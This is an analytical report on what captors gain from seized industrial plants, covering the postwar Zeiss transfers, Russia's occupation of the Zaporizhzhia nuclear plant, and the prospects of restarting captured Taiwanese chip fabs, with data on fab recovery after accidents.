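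The Arsenal factory in Kyiv received a complete production line for one product, the Contax camera. Arsenal was a much older arms works, although Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, says that most of the production site went to Kyiv to form it. Bombing had wrecked the Dresden factory where Zeiss Ikon, majority-owned by Zeiss, made the Contax. On Soviet orders, workers at Jena built new tools for the camera, and the Soviets moved the production line to Kyiv with parts and some German technicians. Arsenal began selling the camera as the Kiev within about two years and was still making close relatives of it in the mid-1980s. Sending the tools, parts and technicians together let Arsenal start quickly, though the design changed little over four decades.

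The removals did great harm in Jena. The CIA's *Research and Development at Carl Zeiss, Jena* (1953) reports that the dismantling destroyed all the scientific data and construction drawings. From 1946 to 1952 the staff mainly worked on replacing the documents they needed to produce at the technical level of 1945 and designing new test equipment. They did little original research because many of the leading scientists were in the Soviet Union. The Soviets also made the staff in Jena take on unfamiliar jobs, such as designing gunnery trainers. By the end of 1952 the factory had largely regained its 1945 level, but it still borrowed some test equipment.

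The most important laboratory at Jena, which grew crystals for optical instruments, was also short of large platinum crucibles, a problem that finding skilled crystal growers would not have solved. Its former suppliers no longer made the crucibles, and it worked with a single faulty one until June 1952.

According to a separate CIA report, which the agency had not evaluated, the Russians ordered that each specialist returning from the Soviet Union get a higher post at Zeiss than before, even if this displaced reliable members of the ruling party. If the report is right, the Soviets had come to value the specialists' experience more in Jena than in the Soviet Union.

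The Zeiss staff in the west had knowledge but no factory, and their records of earlier designs were incomplete. According to Schramm's comparison of the two firms, *Präzision als Leitbild?* (2005), the gaps forced them to recalculate their microscope optics. This was slow because a good microscope lens contains several pieces of glass whose shapes and spacing a designer has to choose together, and in the 1940s teams traced the paths of light through them largely by hand. The western firm, in Oberkochen, introduced its new standard microscope in 1950.

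The western firm therefore needed about five years to launch a new microscope, and the eastern one about six to recover its earlier technical level. The comparison is rough, because Jena was trying to restore a much wider range of products. The two firms cooperated closely until 1953, according to the DPMA. More than 1,600 scientists, designers and skilled workers crossed from Jena to the west between 1945 and 1961, according to what appears to be a Zeiss company brochure on the website Pacific Rim Camera. Oberkochen owed its recovery to this steady flow of skilled people as well as to the few whom the Americans took in 1945.

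Jena recovered well. In 1965 it brought out a successful instrument that used a laser to analyse materials, and Schramm finds that its conventional optics could still compete when East Germany collapsed. From about 1970, though, it increasingly copied other firms. In 1979 it estimated that it was about seven years behind its competitors in microscopes, and it largely caught up with a new series in 1982. Schramm attributes the turn to copying to central planning and a change of generation among the managers. The dismantling probably did not cause this decline, which began more than twenty years later.

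### From Oberkochen to EUV

After German reunification, the Zeiss firm in Jena became a subsidiary of its western counterpart in Oberkochen, according to Zeiss' *Geschichte der Standorte*. The western firm's semiconductor business now makes the optics for all of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Glass absorbs EUV light, so these machines use mirrors instead of lenses, and Zeiss polishes the mirrors to within a fraction of a nanometre.

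This technology did not yet exist when the group left Jena in 1945. In 1978 the American company GCA launched one of the first commercial wafer steppers, machines that print a chip pattern onto a wafer one small area at a time, with a lens from Zeiss in Oberkochen. Zeiss began working with ASML in the 1980s. EUV optics took from the 1990s until the late 2010s to reach mass production. The move west had kept together a group of people who could train successors, in a country where they could work with foreign customers and suppliers.

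From the late 1960s, Jena also built equipment for printing chip patterns, so the western firm was not the only one with the inherited skills. But Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to East Germany, and East German industry could not supply enough good electronic parts. In the 1980s the Zeiss group in the east also made chips, mostly by copying Western circuits that East Germany had obtained illegally. According to Schramm, this did not even narrow the gap with the West. Historians mostly agree that East Germany's economy was too small to develop the technology alone. This fits Brooks's argument about alliances between firms, although central planning would have held Jena back in any case.

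### When machines, documents and people are useful alone

| Transfer | What the captor or new firm had | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-2, United States | parts, papers, leading engineers | launch in April 1946 | new missile, the Redstone, flew in 1953 |
| V-2, Soviet Union | factory, parts, other engineers | launch in October 1947 | Soviet copy in service in 1950 |
| Jet engines, Soviet Union | engines, factories, designers | fighters flew in April 1946 | new turboprop in the mid-1950s |
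| Jet engines, France | designers | engine ran in 1948 | in service in the mid-1950s |
| Contax camera, Soviet Union | tools, parts, some technicians | on sale within about two years | similar models until the mid-1980s |
| Microscopes, Oberkochen | leading staff, incomplete papers | new model in 1950 | improved series for decades |

The early successes mostly came from using German parts or finished engines. New designs usually took five to ten years, even when the original designers worked on them.

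Captured machines are most useful without their operators when they do general work, as lathes do. Test equipment built for one firm's instruments is of little use to anyone else and is hard for that firm to replace. Engineers who already make something similar can also copy a product from a finished example alone, as the Soviet copy of the Nene jet engine shows.

At both Jena and Oberkochen, experienced staff who had lost their papers could recreate them, but this took years. Outsiders who had the papers struggled more, and often could not get a process to work, because the papers left out what the original staff took for granted. This is the best historical evidence that tacit knowledge matters, but it is easy to overstate, because shortages of steel and platinum also caused delays that might look like a lack of know-how.

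People are the most adaptable of the three, but they need workshops, materials and an employer who uses their work. The deported Germans did good engineering under coercion, which supports Liberman. No one can say how much more they would have done willingly, which is the difficulty Brooks had in mind when he wrote about supervising skilled workers.

Every captor in these cases also had capable engineers of its own. Japan, for example, sent oil technicians to the East Indies. Without their own engineers, the Soviets could hardly have used the drawings at Nordhausen or replaced the German engineers within a few years. An occupier without such engineers has more reason to keep a captured plant and its staff together, as Russia has tried to do at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since 2022.

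## What has Russia gained from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant?

Russia has held Europe's largest nuclear power plant since March 2022, but the plant has sent no electricity to any grid since that September. It should have been easy to take over, because its six reactors are VVERs, a Soviet design that Russia still builds, and much of the Ukrainian staff stayed at first. The reactors have stayed shut more because of the war than because of any lack of know-how. Russia has still gained something, because Ukraine lost the power and Russia holds an asset that Ukraine badly wants back.

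### The seizure

Russian troops attacked the plant, on the Dnipro river in southern Ukraine, on the night of 3–4 March 2022. Shelling set a training building on fire and damaged a building at unit 1 and a transformer at unit 6, but no radiation escaped. By morning only unit 4 was supplying much power, at 60% of its capacity. The damage outside the reactor buildings lasted longer. Early fighting damaged the switching equipment for five of the plant's six 330-kilovolt (kV) power lines, according to *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

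The Russians left the Ukrainian operators at the controls. The operators still worked for Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, but their managers needed a Russian commander's approval for technical decisions. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, sent specialists to the site. The plant's main lines ran to the Ukrainian grid, so it kept supplying Ukraine for six months under Russian occupation.

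### From partial output to cold shutdown

Two or three reactors usually ran in the spring and summer of 2022. On 25 August, damage to the last main line cut both running reactors off from the grid, for the first time in the plant's history. By 3 September only unit 6 was running, and it last supplied the grid on 5 September, when a fire forced operators to disconnect the backup line. For the next six days, unit 6 powered only the plant. After repair crews restored the line, Energoatom shut the reactor down on 11 September.

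Some units then spent long periods in hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but operators keep the cooling water hot and under pressure. This let the plant make steam and heat the nearby town of Enerhodar. In cold shutdown the water is below boiling point and the reactor needs less attention. All six reactors have been in cold shutdown since April 2024.

From the last delivery to early December 2026, the plant lost 51 months of output, more than three times what Kuwait's oil industry lost after the 1991 fires. Yet the IAEA's inspectors found no new damage to the reactor units themselves in the summer of 2025. (A drone did hit the turbine hall of unit 6 on 30 May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine's nuclear sites*.)

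### Losing the staff

The plant had about 12,000 employees before the war. Russian forces detained its director, Ihor Murashov, for a few days shortly before Vladimir Putin declared the plant Russian federal property in October 2022. A new Rosatom subsidiary pressed the staff to sign contracts, and former employees have told journalists of beatings and torture. From February 2024 the Russian management barred anyone still employed by Energoatom, and it told the IAEA it had 4,500 staff.

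That was enough to look after reactors that were not running. In 2025 the IAEA's team found at least three authorised people for each of the six control rooms, but maintenance was less thorough than at a normally operating plant. The team could not fully judge the staff's qualifications, partly because security personnel sometimes stopped staff from talking openly. In September 2026 the *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026) criticised Russia for still detaining Ukrainian employees.

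Rosatom runs about a dozen reactors of almost the same kind, so it could bring in staff from its own plants, but few engineers want to move to the front line. The plant's Russian management said in November 2026 that Ukrainian attacks had killed 15 employees since April (The Straits Times, *Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant worker killed in drone strike, Russian management says*, 2026). *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* (Katola, 2026) reports that the IAEA had recorded three staff deaths since 29 October, one of them only alleged by Russian officials. The agency does not name an attacker, and its head, Rafael Grossi, said it could not verify many of the two sides' claims (Kommersant, 2026).

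### American fuel and Russian reactors

Ukraine had spent years reducing its dependence on Russian nuclear suppliers, so the Soviet-designed plant that Russia captured contained some American technology. Several of the reactors held fuel from Westinghouse, an American company. Its joint venture in Kharkiv had also supplied control systems to Ukrainian plants. In March 2023 the US Department of Energy warned Rosatom that the plant contained American technical data that Rosatom had no right to use.

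A fuel assembly has to match the reactor's cooling flow, and operators need its maker's data to calculate how the core will behave. Rosatom cannot expect Westinghouse's help with the fuel or the control systems. But it makes its own fuel and controls for this type of reactor, so it could replace the American ones without inventing anything, though that would take time, money and probably a lot of testing.

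Spare parts have been a smaller problem. Annual maintenance of the emergency generators fell behind in 2025, reportedly because some parts took a long time to buy.

### Water for one reactor, perhaps two

The plant used to draw its cooling water from the Kakhovka reservoir, which emptied after the dam broke on 6 June 2023. Russian forces held the dam, and the evidence points to an explosion inside it, though Russia blames Ukraine. If Russia did blow up the dam, it badly damaged the prospects of the most valuable power plant it had captured.

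Workers drilled wells to replace the lost water. By 2025 the wells supplied up to 300 cubic metres an hour, enough to cool six reactors in cold shutdown. A running reactor needs far more. At full power each one produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat and turns a third of it into electricity, leaving 2,000 megawatts to get rid of. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so if evaporation removed all that heat, the reactor would use

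2,000 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 830 kilograms a second, or about 3,000 cubic metres an hour

That is ten times what the wells provide. The true figure would be lower, because some heat escapes without evaporating water. The plant can also draw on a large cooling pond, but even with no reactor running, the pond's level fell by 57 centimetres over the summer of 2025, to 13.43 metres. If the water in the channel that feeds the plant's pumps drops below 12 metres, the plant can no longer cool its main transformers, so workers built a dam across the channel to hold the level up.

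The Russian management has designed a pumping station to refill the pond. It told the IAEA in June 2025 that the station could support one or possibly two reactors, and that construction could start only after the war. Grossi said in Ukrinform's *ZNPP reactors should not be restarted until war ends* that one of the cooling towers may also need to be demolished after a fire in August 2024.

### Twenty-eight blackouts

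A nuclear plant needs electricity from outside even when it produces none, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel and pumps have to cool it. Before the war, Zaporizhzhia had ten high-voltage lines, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*. By late 2026 it relied on a single 330 kV line.

The plant lost all outside power nine times in the 40 months between the start of the war and 4 July 2025, then 19 more times in less than 17 months. One outage lasted a month, from 23 September to 23 October 2025, before both sides allowed the repairs described in the Arms Control Association's *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia*. Another lasted from 20 August to 7 September 2026.

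The plant's 28th loss of external power began on 25 November 2026. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that four diesel generators started automatically, and that staff later stopped two and turned off the site's heating to save fuel. They also stopped the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, planning to restart them from time to time as temperatures rose. Power returned on 5 December, after the IAEA arranged its ninth local ceasefire, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026). The main 750 kV line still needed repairs.

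Diesel was also scarce. Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reports that the plant received 100 tonnes at the start of December, reportedly its first delivery since March. That is hard to reconcile with the European Union's September statement, in which it thanked Ukraine for letting the plant refill its diesel tanks.

The staff could switch off the reactor pumps because the fuel had been cooling for four years. A reactor that has just stopped still gives off around 6% of its full heat, or 180 megawatts, and immediately needs steady cooling. If blackouts continued at the recent rate of slightly more than one a month, a restarted reactor would face an emergency shutdown about every month, with only diesel generators to run its cooling pumps. This risk is probably the strongest reason not to restart a reactor, and Russia cannot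 remove it without Ukraine's cooperation. The line that came back on 5 December runs through territory that Ukraine controls, and Ukrainian crews had repaired it earlier in the year.

### No way to send the power to Russia

Even a safe reactor would need power lines to carry its electricity to users. The plant can receive some power from the Russian grid through its 150 kV switchyard, but exporting the output of a 1,000-megawatt reactor requires much larger lines. In May 2025 Greenpeace said that satellite images showed Russia building a high-voltage line along the occupied coast, apparently towards the plant. When the IAEA's team asked about plans to connect the plant to the Russian grid, the management either called the matter confidential or had no information.

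Building such a line is routine for Russia's power industry, though drones can cut it as they cut the others. The new line would also need a backup. RFE/RL (2025) reported that in October 2025 Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds for a restart without an external source of power.

### Licences without electricity

Russia's nuclear regulator licensed unit 1 in December 2025, unit 2 in February 2026 and unit 6 in October 2026, with unit 6's licence running until October 2036, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). The plant expects a licence for unit 3 in March 2027. The operators say a licence does not guarantee that generation will resume, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026). The IAEA had heard in 2025 that the licences would probably require the plant to solve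 its power and water problems before any unit left cold shutdown.

The licences may matter more as a claim to ownership than as a step towards running the plant. Neither the UN General Assembly nor the IAEA's governing board recognises Russia's annexation of the region, and under Ukrainian law Energoatom is still the operator. This leaves it unclear who would pay for an accident. The Vienna Convention, which covers nuclear liability in both countries, makes the operator pay but exempts accidents caused directly by armed conflict. Ukraine could sue over any electricity Russia sold. In 2023 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay the Ukrainian gas company Naftogaz $5 billion for property seized in Crimea.

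Legal risk is probably the weakest obstacle. It might deter foreign suppliers, insurers and customers, but Rosatom can do without most of them. The prospect of lawsuits also did not stop Russia from taking the plant or licensing its reactors.

### Which obstacles would outlast the war?

Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, said in September 2026 that he had approved a plan to restart the plant at the first opportunity, but that military risks were only growing (RIA Novosti, 2026). The units would start in stages (Vedomosti, 2026). Likhachev and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had agreed in June 2025 that a restart would be unwise in the military situation at the time, and the IAEA's *Update 296* (2025) repeated that the reactors could not restart while the conflict endangered the site.

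A lasting ceasefire would remove some of the obstacles but leave others:

| Obstacle | After a lasting ceasefire | What Russia would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power | mostly solved by repairs | access to lines through Ukrainian territory, or new ones |
| Staff | recruitment becomes easier | operators trained and licensed for each unit |
| Cooling water | still short | a pumping station, then a much larger supply for all six units |
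| Fuel and controls | unchanged | Russian replacements and testing |
| Connection to Russia | easier to build | large lines with a backup |
| Ownership and liability | depends on the terms | a settlement with Ukraine, or willingness to do without one |

Of the obstacles to restarting the plant, only the fuel and the controls are mainly technical, and Russia has the industry to solve them. The war also caused the water shortage, but peace alone would not refill the reservoir. With a secure ceasefire, Rosatom could probably restart one reactor within a few years. Restarting all six would take much longer, because even the planned pumping station would supply enough water for only one or two.

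Zaporizhzhia is therefore weak evidence on whether a captor can master unfamiliar technology. It also does not prove that Russia could not have run a reactor, since a government willing to accept more danger might have tried. German crews at Maikop also worked close to the front, but an oil well does not become dangerous when it loses power. A nuclear plant cannot run safely on the intermittent supplies that might keep a simpler industry going.

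### What Russia gained without running the plant

Russia has gained most by denying Ukraine the plant's electricity. Zaporizhzhia had six of Ukraine's 15 working reactors and produced about a fifth of the country's electricity before the war. If its 5.7 gigawatts of capacity had run 70% of the time, it would have generated about 35 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 150 in total by December 2026. Ukraine would not have needed all of that, because the war also closed factories and drove millions of people abroad. But Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukraine's other power stations, and even two or three of the missing reactors would have helped during the blackouts that followed.

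Russia has also used the site militarily, keeping troops and equipment there. The IAEA's team reported a military presence in the western parts of the turbine halls, which it could not visit. Ukraine cannot shell these positions as freely as it could an ordinary factory, though the drone attacks show that this protection is incomplete. Russia also has to guard, staff and supply a plant that earns nothing.

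Russia could have denied Ukraine the same electricity with missiles, but a wrecked plant would have been worth much less in negotiations. An American peace plan of November 2025 proposed restarting Zaporizhzhia under IAEA supervision and giving each country half of its electricity. The following month, Volodymyr Zelensky said that Washington had suggested a company owned equally by the United States, Ukraine and Russia, while Kyiv preferred one without Russia. Both American proposals would have given Russia a share of the output from a plant that it had been unable to run for itself.

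## Which lessons hold for chip factories, and which do not?

A captured leading-edge fab would probably be harder to restart than any plant in the wartime cases, because no Chinese company sells a machine that can do the work of ASML's. Rosatom, by contrast, makes its own fuel and controls for reactors like those at Zaporizhzhia. The wartime cases still show that captured plants usually stay shut for lack of parts, staff, supplies or safety. They can't show how long a fab takes to recover, because no army has wrecked or captured a leading-edge one. The best evidence on recovery time comes from earthquakes, fires and power cuts, after which fabs have needed between three days and nearly seven months.

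### How a fab compares with older targets

| | Oil field | Refinery | Bearing works | Nuclear plant | Leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of value | oil in the ground | processing equipment | machine tools and machinists | reactors and a grid to sell to | tools, tuned recipes and staff |
| Long-lead equipment | few items | compressors, crackers | large presses | reactor parts, transformers | most of the main tools |
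| Suppliers | many | several | many | few | one for EUV, a few for most other tools |
| Staff | drillers from any field | trained operators | many semi-skilled workers | operators licensed for each unit | engineers who know one process |
| Consumables | pipe, drilling fluid | crude, catalysts | steel | fuel, cooling water, outside power | very pure gases and chemicals, parts, steady power |
| Stocks of the product | weeks or months | weeks | months (Germany, 1943) | almost none | weeks or months |
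| Substitutes | other fields | spare capacity elsewhere | simpler bearings, imports | other power stations | few, except older chips for some uses |
| Loss of value over time | slow | slow | slow | slow | fast |

After Norton-Griffiths blocked the wells at Ploiești, the oil was still in the ground, and anyone with a drilling rig could reach it. A fab has no comparable natural resource to recover. Silicon is cheap, and nearly all of a finished wafer's value comes from the work that tools and engineers have done on it.

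A bearing works is also a poor model for a fab, because it can restart with whichever machine tools still work. A wafer has to pass through every step in order, so a fab that loses all its tools for one step cannot finish any wafers. A fab resembles a refinery or the synthetic fuel plant at Leuna in this respect. But a large fab usually has several tools for each step, so losing one reduces output but does not stop it.

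The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant is the closest match to a chip factory in its need for specialized staff and steady power. Its operators trained for particular units, and a chip factory's engineers spend years tuning one process. Rosatom could draw on crews from about a dozen similar reactors. But outside TSMC, only Samsung and Intel have many engineers with experience of comparable chips, and neither would be likely to lend them to a captor.

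Stocks of chips would give users some time, though perhaps less than German engine makers had in 1943. TSMC held 80 days of inventory at the end of March 2026, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The company attributed a recent rise in that figure to its newest production lines, so much of the inventory was probably unfinished wafers, which are of little use if the fab stops. Customers also hold chips, but nobody publishes a total.

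Chips are also harder to replace than ball bearings, which an aircraft designer could swap for something simpler. A company that designs a chip for TSMC's process must adapt the circuits to Samsung's process and test them again before Samsung can make it. That often takes more than a year, and Samsung then needs free capacity.

### A lead that fades

A leading-edge fab that stands idle for three years produces chips that rivals have overtaken, whereas an oil field that an occupier takes three years to restore still produces the same oil. A new generation of chips arrives about every three years. TSMC began volume production of its 3-nanometre chips in late 2022 and its 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, and it has scheduled the next full generation for 2028.

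For a captor, what matters is how far the fab is ahead of its own industry:

lead at restart = lead at capture − time to restart

Unlike restarting oil production, restarting a captured fab has a deadline, because China's own fabs keep improving in the meantime. If the captured fab is five years ahead of China's best and takes three years to restart, it will be only two years ahead when it reopens, assuming China's fabs improve at a steady pace. If the restart takes five years, or China's fabs improve fast enough to catch up sooner, China gains capacity but no better technology.

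However, a captured fab could lose its lead and still be useful for a decade or more, because chips that are no longer the most advanced still sell. TSMC started mass production of 5-nanometre chips in 2020, yet they brought in 36% of its wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other generation. Another 26% came from chips older than the 7-nanometre generation.

The fading lead also complicates recovery for the original owner. If Taiwan got a wrecked fab back after four years, TSMC would be unlikely to rebuild the same production line. It would buy newer tools or invest in sites abroad instead. Kuwait's oil company wanted to restore its old output, but a fab's old production may no longer be worth restoring.

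### How fabs recover from accidents

Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the chips used in cars, has a factory at Naka, north-east of Tokyo. Three earthquakes and a fire interrupted production there between 2011 and 2021. Other fabs have lost power, water or clean materials. The table compares these accidents with two earthquakes at TSMC.

| Fab and event | Tools damaged | Wafers lost | Recovery time |
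|---|---|---|---|
| Naka, earthquake, March 2011 | many, no count | no figure | 12 weeks to restart, 29 weeks to full supply (forecast) |
| Naka, earthquake, November 2016 | no figure | no figure | 3 days to full capacity |
| Naka, earthquake, February 2021 | no figure | no figure | 8 days to full capacity |
| Naka, fire, March 2021 | 23 | about a quarter of those in progress | 4 weeks to restart, 14 weeks to full capacity |
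| Samsung, Texas freeze, February 2021 | no figure | about 71,000 affected | about 6 weeks to 90% |
| NXP, Texas freeze, February 2021 | no figure | about a month's production | about a month to first restart |
| Infineon, Texas freeze, February 2021 | no figure | no figure | 15–19 weeks to full output (forecast) |
| Kioxia, contamination, early 2022 | none | about 7 exabytes of memory for one partner | about a month |
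| TSMC, earthquake, April 2024 | no critical tools | some, no count | 3 days for the tools |
| TSMC, earthquake, January 2025 | no count | tens of thousands (press estimates) | days |

The 2011 earthquake did the most damage. ElectroIQ (2011) reports early concern that the Naka site might be beyond saving. Renesas first aimed to restart some production in July, but according to Renesas (2011), mass production resumed on its two lines on 1 and 6 June. The company expected supply to return to its earlier level by the end of September, a month earlier than it had planned in May. If the factory made nothing until 1 June and output then rose steadily until the end of September, it lost about 4.7 months of normal production. This estimate is rough because the September target included chips that Renesas was making at other sites.

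The two milder earthquakes show how much recovery time depends on the damage to equipment. Renesas had all its machines running again three days after the 2016 earthquake, despite a second tremor during the restart. Evertiq's *Renesas Naka facility is back to full operation* reports that the Naka site was back at full capacity eight days after the February 2021 earthquake.

A fire broke out there less than a month later, on 19 March 2021. Renesas at first counted 11 damaged tools, then found 12 more, according to Evertiq. Workers cleaned above the clean room's ceiling and below its floor, and replaced its air filters. Production restarted on 17 April at just under 10% of capacity, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021). Renesas planned to reach 100% by the end of May, but the factory had reached only 88% by then, according to its *UPDATE 9* (2021). The factory reached full capacity on 24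 June.

The factory lost 29 days of output between the fire and the restart. If capacity then rose in a straight line between the published figures, it lost another 22 days' worth by the end of May and one or two more in June. In total, the building that burned lost about 52 days, or 1.7 months, of normal production. Customers had to wait longer for their chips, because a wafer takes weeks to go through the fab. In *UPDATE 10* (2021), Renesas expected shipments to recover only around the third week of July, four months after the fire.

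A winter storm stopped the Texas fabs by cutting off their power and water. Infineon restored its infrastructure within a week of the shutdown on 15 February, but did not expect to return to its earlier output until June (Infineon, 2021). NXP lost about a month of wafer production at two fabs. Samsung told investors that the storm had affected about 71,000 wafers and caused 300 to 400 billion won of damage, up to about $360 million. Kim (2021) reports that Samsung called its factory fully normal on 31 March, although production was at 90%. ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* quotes a Samsung executive saying that the company knew about the cuts in advance and had time to prepare. A fab that lost power without warning would probably have done worse.

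A fab can also lose a lot of output while its machines and utilities are working. In early 2022 a contaminated material spoiled flash memory at two Japanese factories that Kioxia runs with the American company Western Digital. Western Digital estimated that it lost about 7 exabytes (7 billion gigabytes) of its own supply. The research firm TrendForce had calculated that an earlier estimate of 6.5 exabytes was 13% of the partners' output for the quarter, or about 0.4 months of production. The full loss may have been higher if that estimate left out Kioxia's share.

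TSMC has recovered fastest, partly because it designs its fabs for earthquakes. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, it had more than 70% of its tools working within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. It reported that its EUV machines were undamaged and that it lost about NT$3 billion. A smaller earthquake in January 2025, closer to its southern fabs, cost it more, about NT$5.3 billion after insurance. Both earthquakes mostly damaged wafers that were in the machines at the time.

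### Why these are best cases

Renesas had a lot of outside help in restarting its Naka factory. Evertiq's *Renesas restarts Naka operations ahead of schedule* (2011) reports more than 2,000 support workers from other companies after the earthquake. After the fire, equipment makers, materials suppliers, builders and partner firms sent up to 1,600 people a day, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). A captor in Taiwan could send plenty of builders, but the technicians who know the machines work mostly for American, Dutch and Japanese companies.

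The replacement tools also arrived quickly. Renesas could get 17 of the 23 by the end of April, within six weeks of the fire. It could do without four of the others because some new tools were faster and other fabs could take over part of the work. Four of the seven machines survived at the step where the fire began. Renesas also expected to make up two months of lost capacity elsewhere for 98% of the products it could outsource. This was possible because Naka made older kinds of chip, which several companies know how to produce.

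Replacing the newest equipment would take much longer. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2024. If a war ruined, say, 150, replacing them would take ASML more than three years at that rate, even if it supplied no other customers. As with the gas plant at Ras Laffan, the restart would have to wait for the last essential machine, and extra spending could not bring it forward by much.

Nobody attacked Naka while crews were cleaning it, and the electricity stayed on. Renesas had warned in 2011 that its schedule assumed stable power and no further damage from aftershocks. Taiwan's power stations depend on imported fuel, so a fab there could lose its utilities more than once in the same war. Infineon's Texas fab needed months to recover from a single week without them. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world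 economy. Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed the concern, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). Taiwan had kept its fabs supplied through that year's Gulf crisis, which gives the ministry's position some support, but a blockade of the island itself would be a much harder test.

The accident figures are therefore closer to minimum recovery times. If a war damaged a fab as badly as the fire damaged Naka, three months would be an optimistic estimate for an owner who kept control of the fab. A captor without the suppliers' help might need years.

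### Did the loss of Qatari helium stop any fabs?

The war in the Persian Gulf was an accidental test of whether a shortage of one material can stop chip production. Fabs use helium to cool wafers. Qatar made about 30% of the world's helium, a by-product of natural gas, before the war closed the Strait of Hormuz. A physicist said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon could replace helium but might cost 10,000 times as much.

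Taiwan looked very exposed because in 2025 it got nearly 88% of its imports of rare gases, the customs category that includes helium, from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Two other producers then limited their helium exports. Russia restricted them in April (St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China temporarily banned them on 10 July (Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*).

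Yet there is no sign that chip output fell. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang 2026) found at the end of July that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions. TSMC's revenue in August was 53.3% higher than a year before (TSMC 2026). The company raised its growth forecast for the year from more than 30% in April to about 44% by October, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Revenue also depends on prices and the mix of chips, but a serious loss of wafers would be hard to miss in these figures. In November a chemist who follows the helium market told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. However, one American chipmaker said that one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries.

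Chipmakers had prepared for a helium shortage. TSMC said in April that it had stocks and bought from several regions, and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said much the same. Chipmakers then found new sellers, and by July the United States had become the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Chipmaking uses perhaps a quarter of the world's helium, so the 70% of supply that remained was almost three times what fabs needed. Chipmakers could also afford to pay more than most other buyers, since helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip.

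This is encouraging for fab owners, but it is a weak test of deliberate denial, because nobody was trying to keep helium from Taiwan and ships could still reach the island. After a conquest, the United States could refuse to sell helium to Taiwan, which now depends more on American supply than before. Wang calls the rapid shift to American supply a new concentration risk.

Cutting off helium alone might not stop a captured fab, because Russia is one of the largest producers and China has some of its own. A supply cut works best on something that only one company or a few close allies can make, such as parts for EUV machines. Germany depended on Norway for heavy water in a similar way, at least until it could build its own plant.

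### Why a captor might fail to run the fabs

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable". The technical reason, according to the Baker Institute, is that TSMC's design software, lithography machines and specialty chemicals come from the United States or countries friendly to it.

A lack of maintenance would make things worse. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, think that ASML's advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them. According to the Taiwanese news site yam News (2026), Taiwan's economics ministry and outside experts have argued that a lack of materials and unstable power would paralyse the fabs soon after a war began, even if nobody damaged them.

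The Baker Institute expects that some factory staff would refuse to work for a company under Beijing's control, and that others would do only what they had to. A small loss of care matters a lot when a wafer goes through hundreds of steps. If each of 500 steps leaves 99.99% of the chips intact, about 95% survive the whole process, but at 99.9% per step, only about 61% do. This supports Brooks's argument that an occupier can't easily supervise skilled work.

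Together, these arguments make it very likely that a captured fab would stop operating. They are less convincing as evidence that it would stay shut, because most of them describe the first weeks or months. Opponents mainly argue about what would happen later.

### Why it might succeed in part

A captor would have more than one fab to take parts from. Suppose it holds ten identical production lines, each with a hundred essential machines, and 1% of the machines fail every month with no spares available. If nobody moves machines between lines, only three or four lines will still be complete after a month. If crews can move them, they could probably keep eight or nine lines complete. Real machines are harder to swap, since engineers have to adjust each one to its new line, and the captor would eventually run out of machines to salvage. But salvage could keep the fabs running at reduced output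 for years.

China also has many engineers who have worked around export controls. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with an older kind of lithography machine, at greater cost and with lower yields than TSMC had with EUV. Chinese companies already sell tools for etching wafers and depositing films. China is further behind in lithography, but it may be catching up. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If they are right, China might need to keep captured machines running for only a few years before it could replace them, though a prototype is a long way from reliable factory equipment.

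Many useful chips don't need EUV. If China captured Taiwan's factories but failed to restart the newest lines, it could still make such chips on some of the older lines, where its equipment and experience are much stronger. Yadav and Reason point out that developers can train advanced AI models on older chips if a government is willing to pay. They suggest the total cost might be ten to twenty times as high as with the newest chips, or less.

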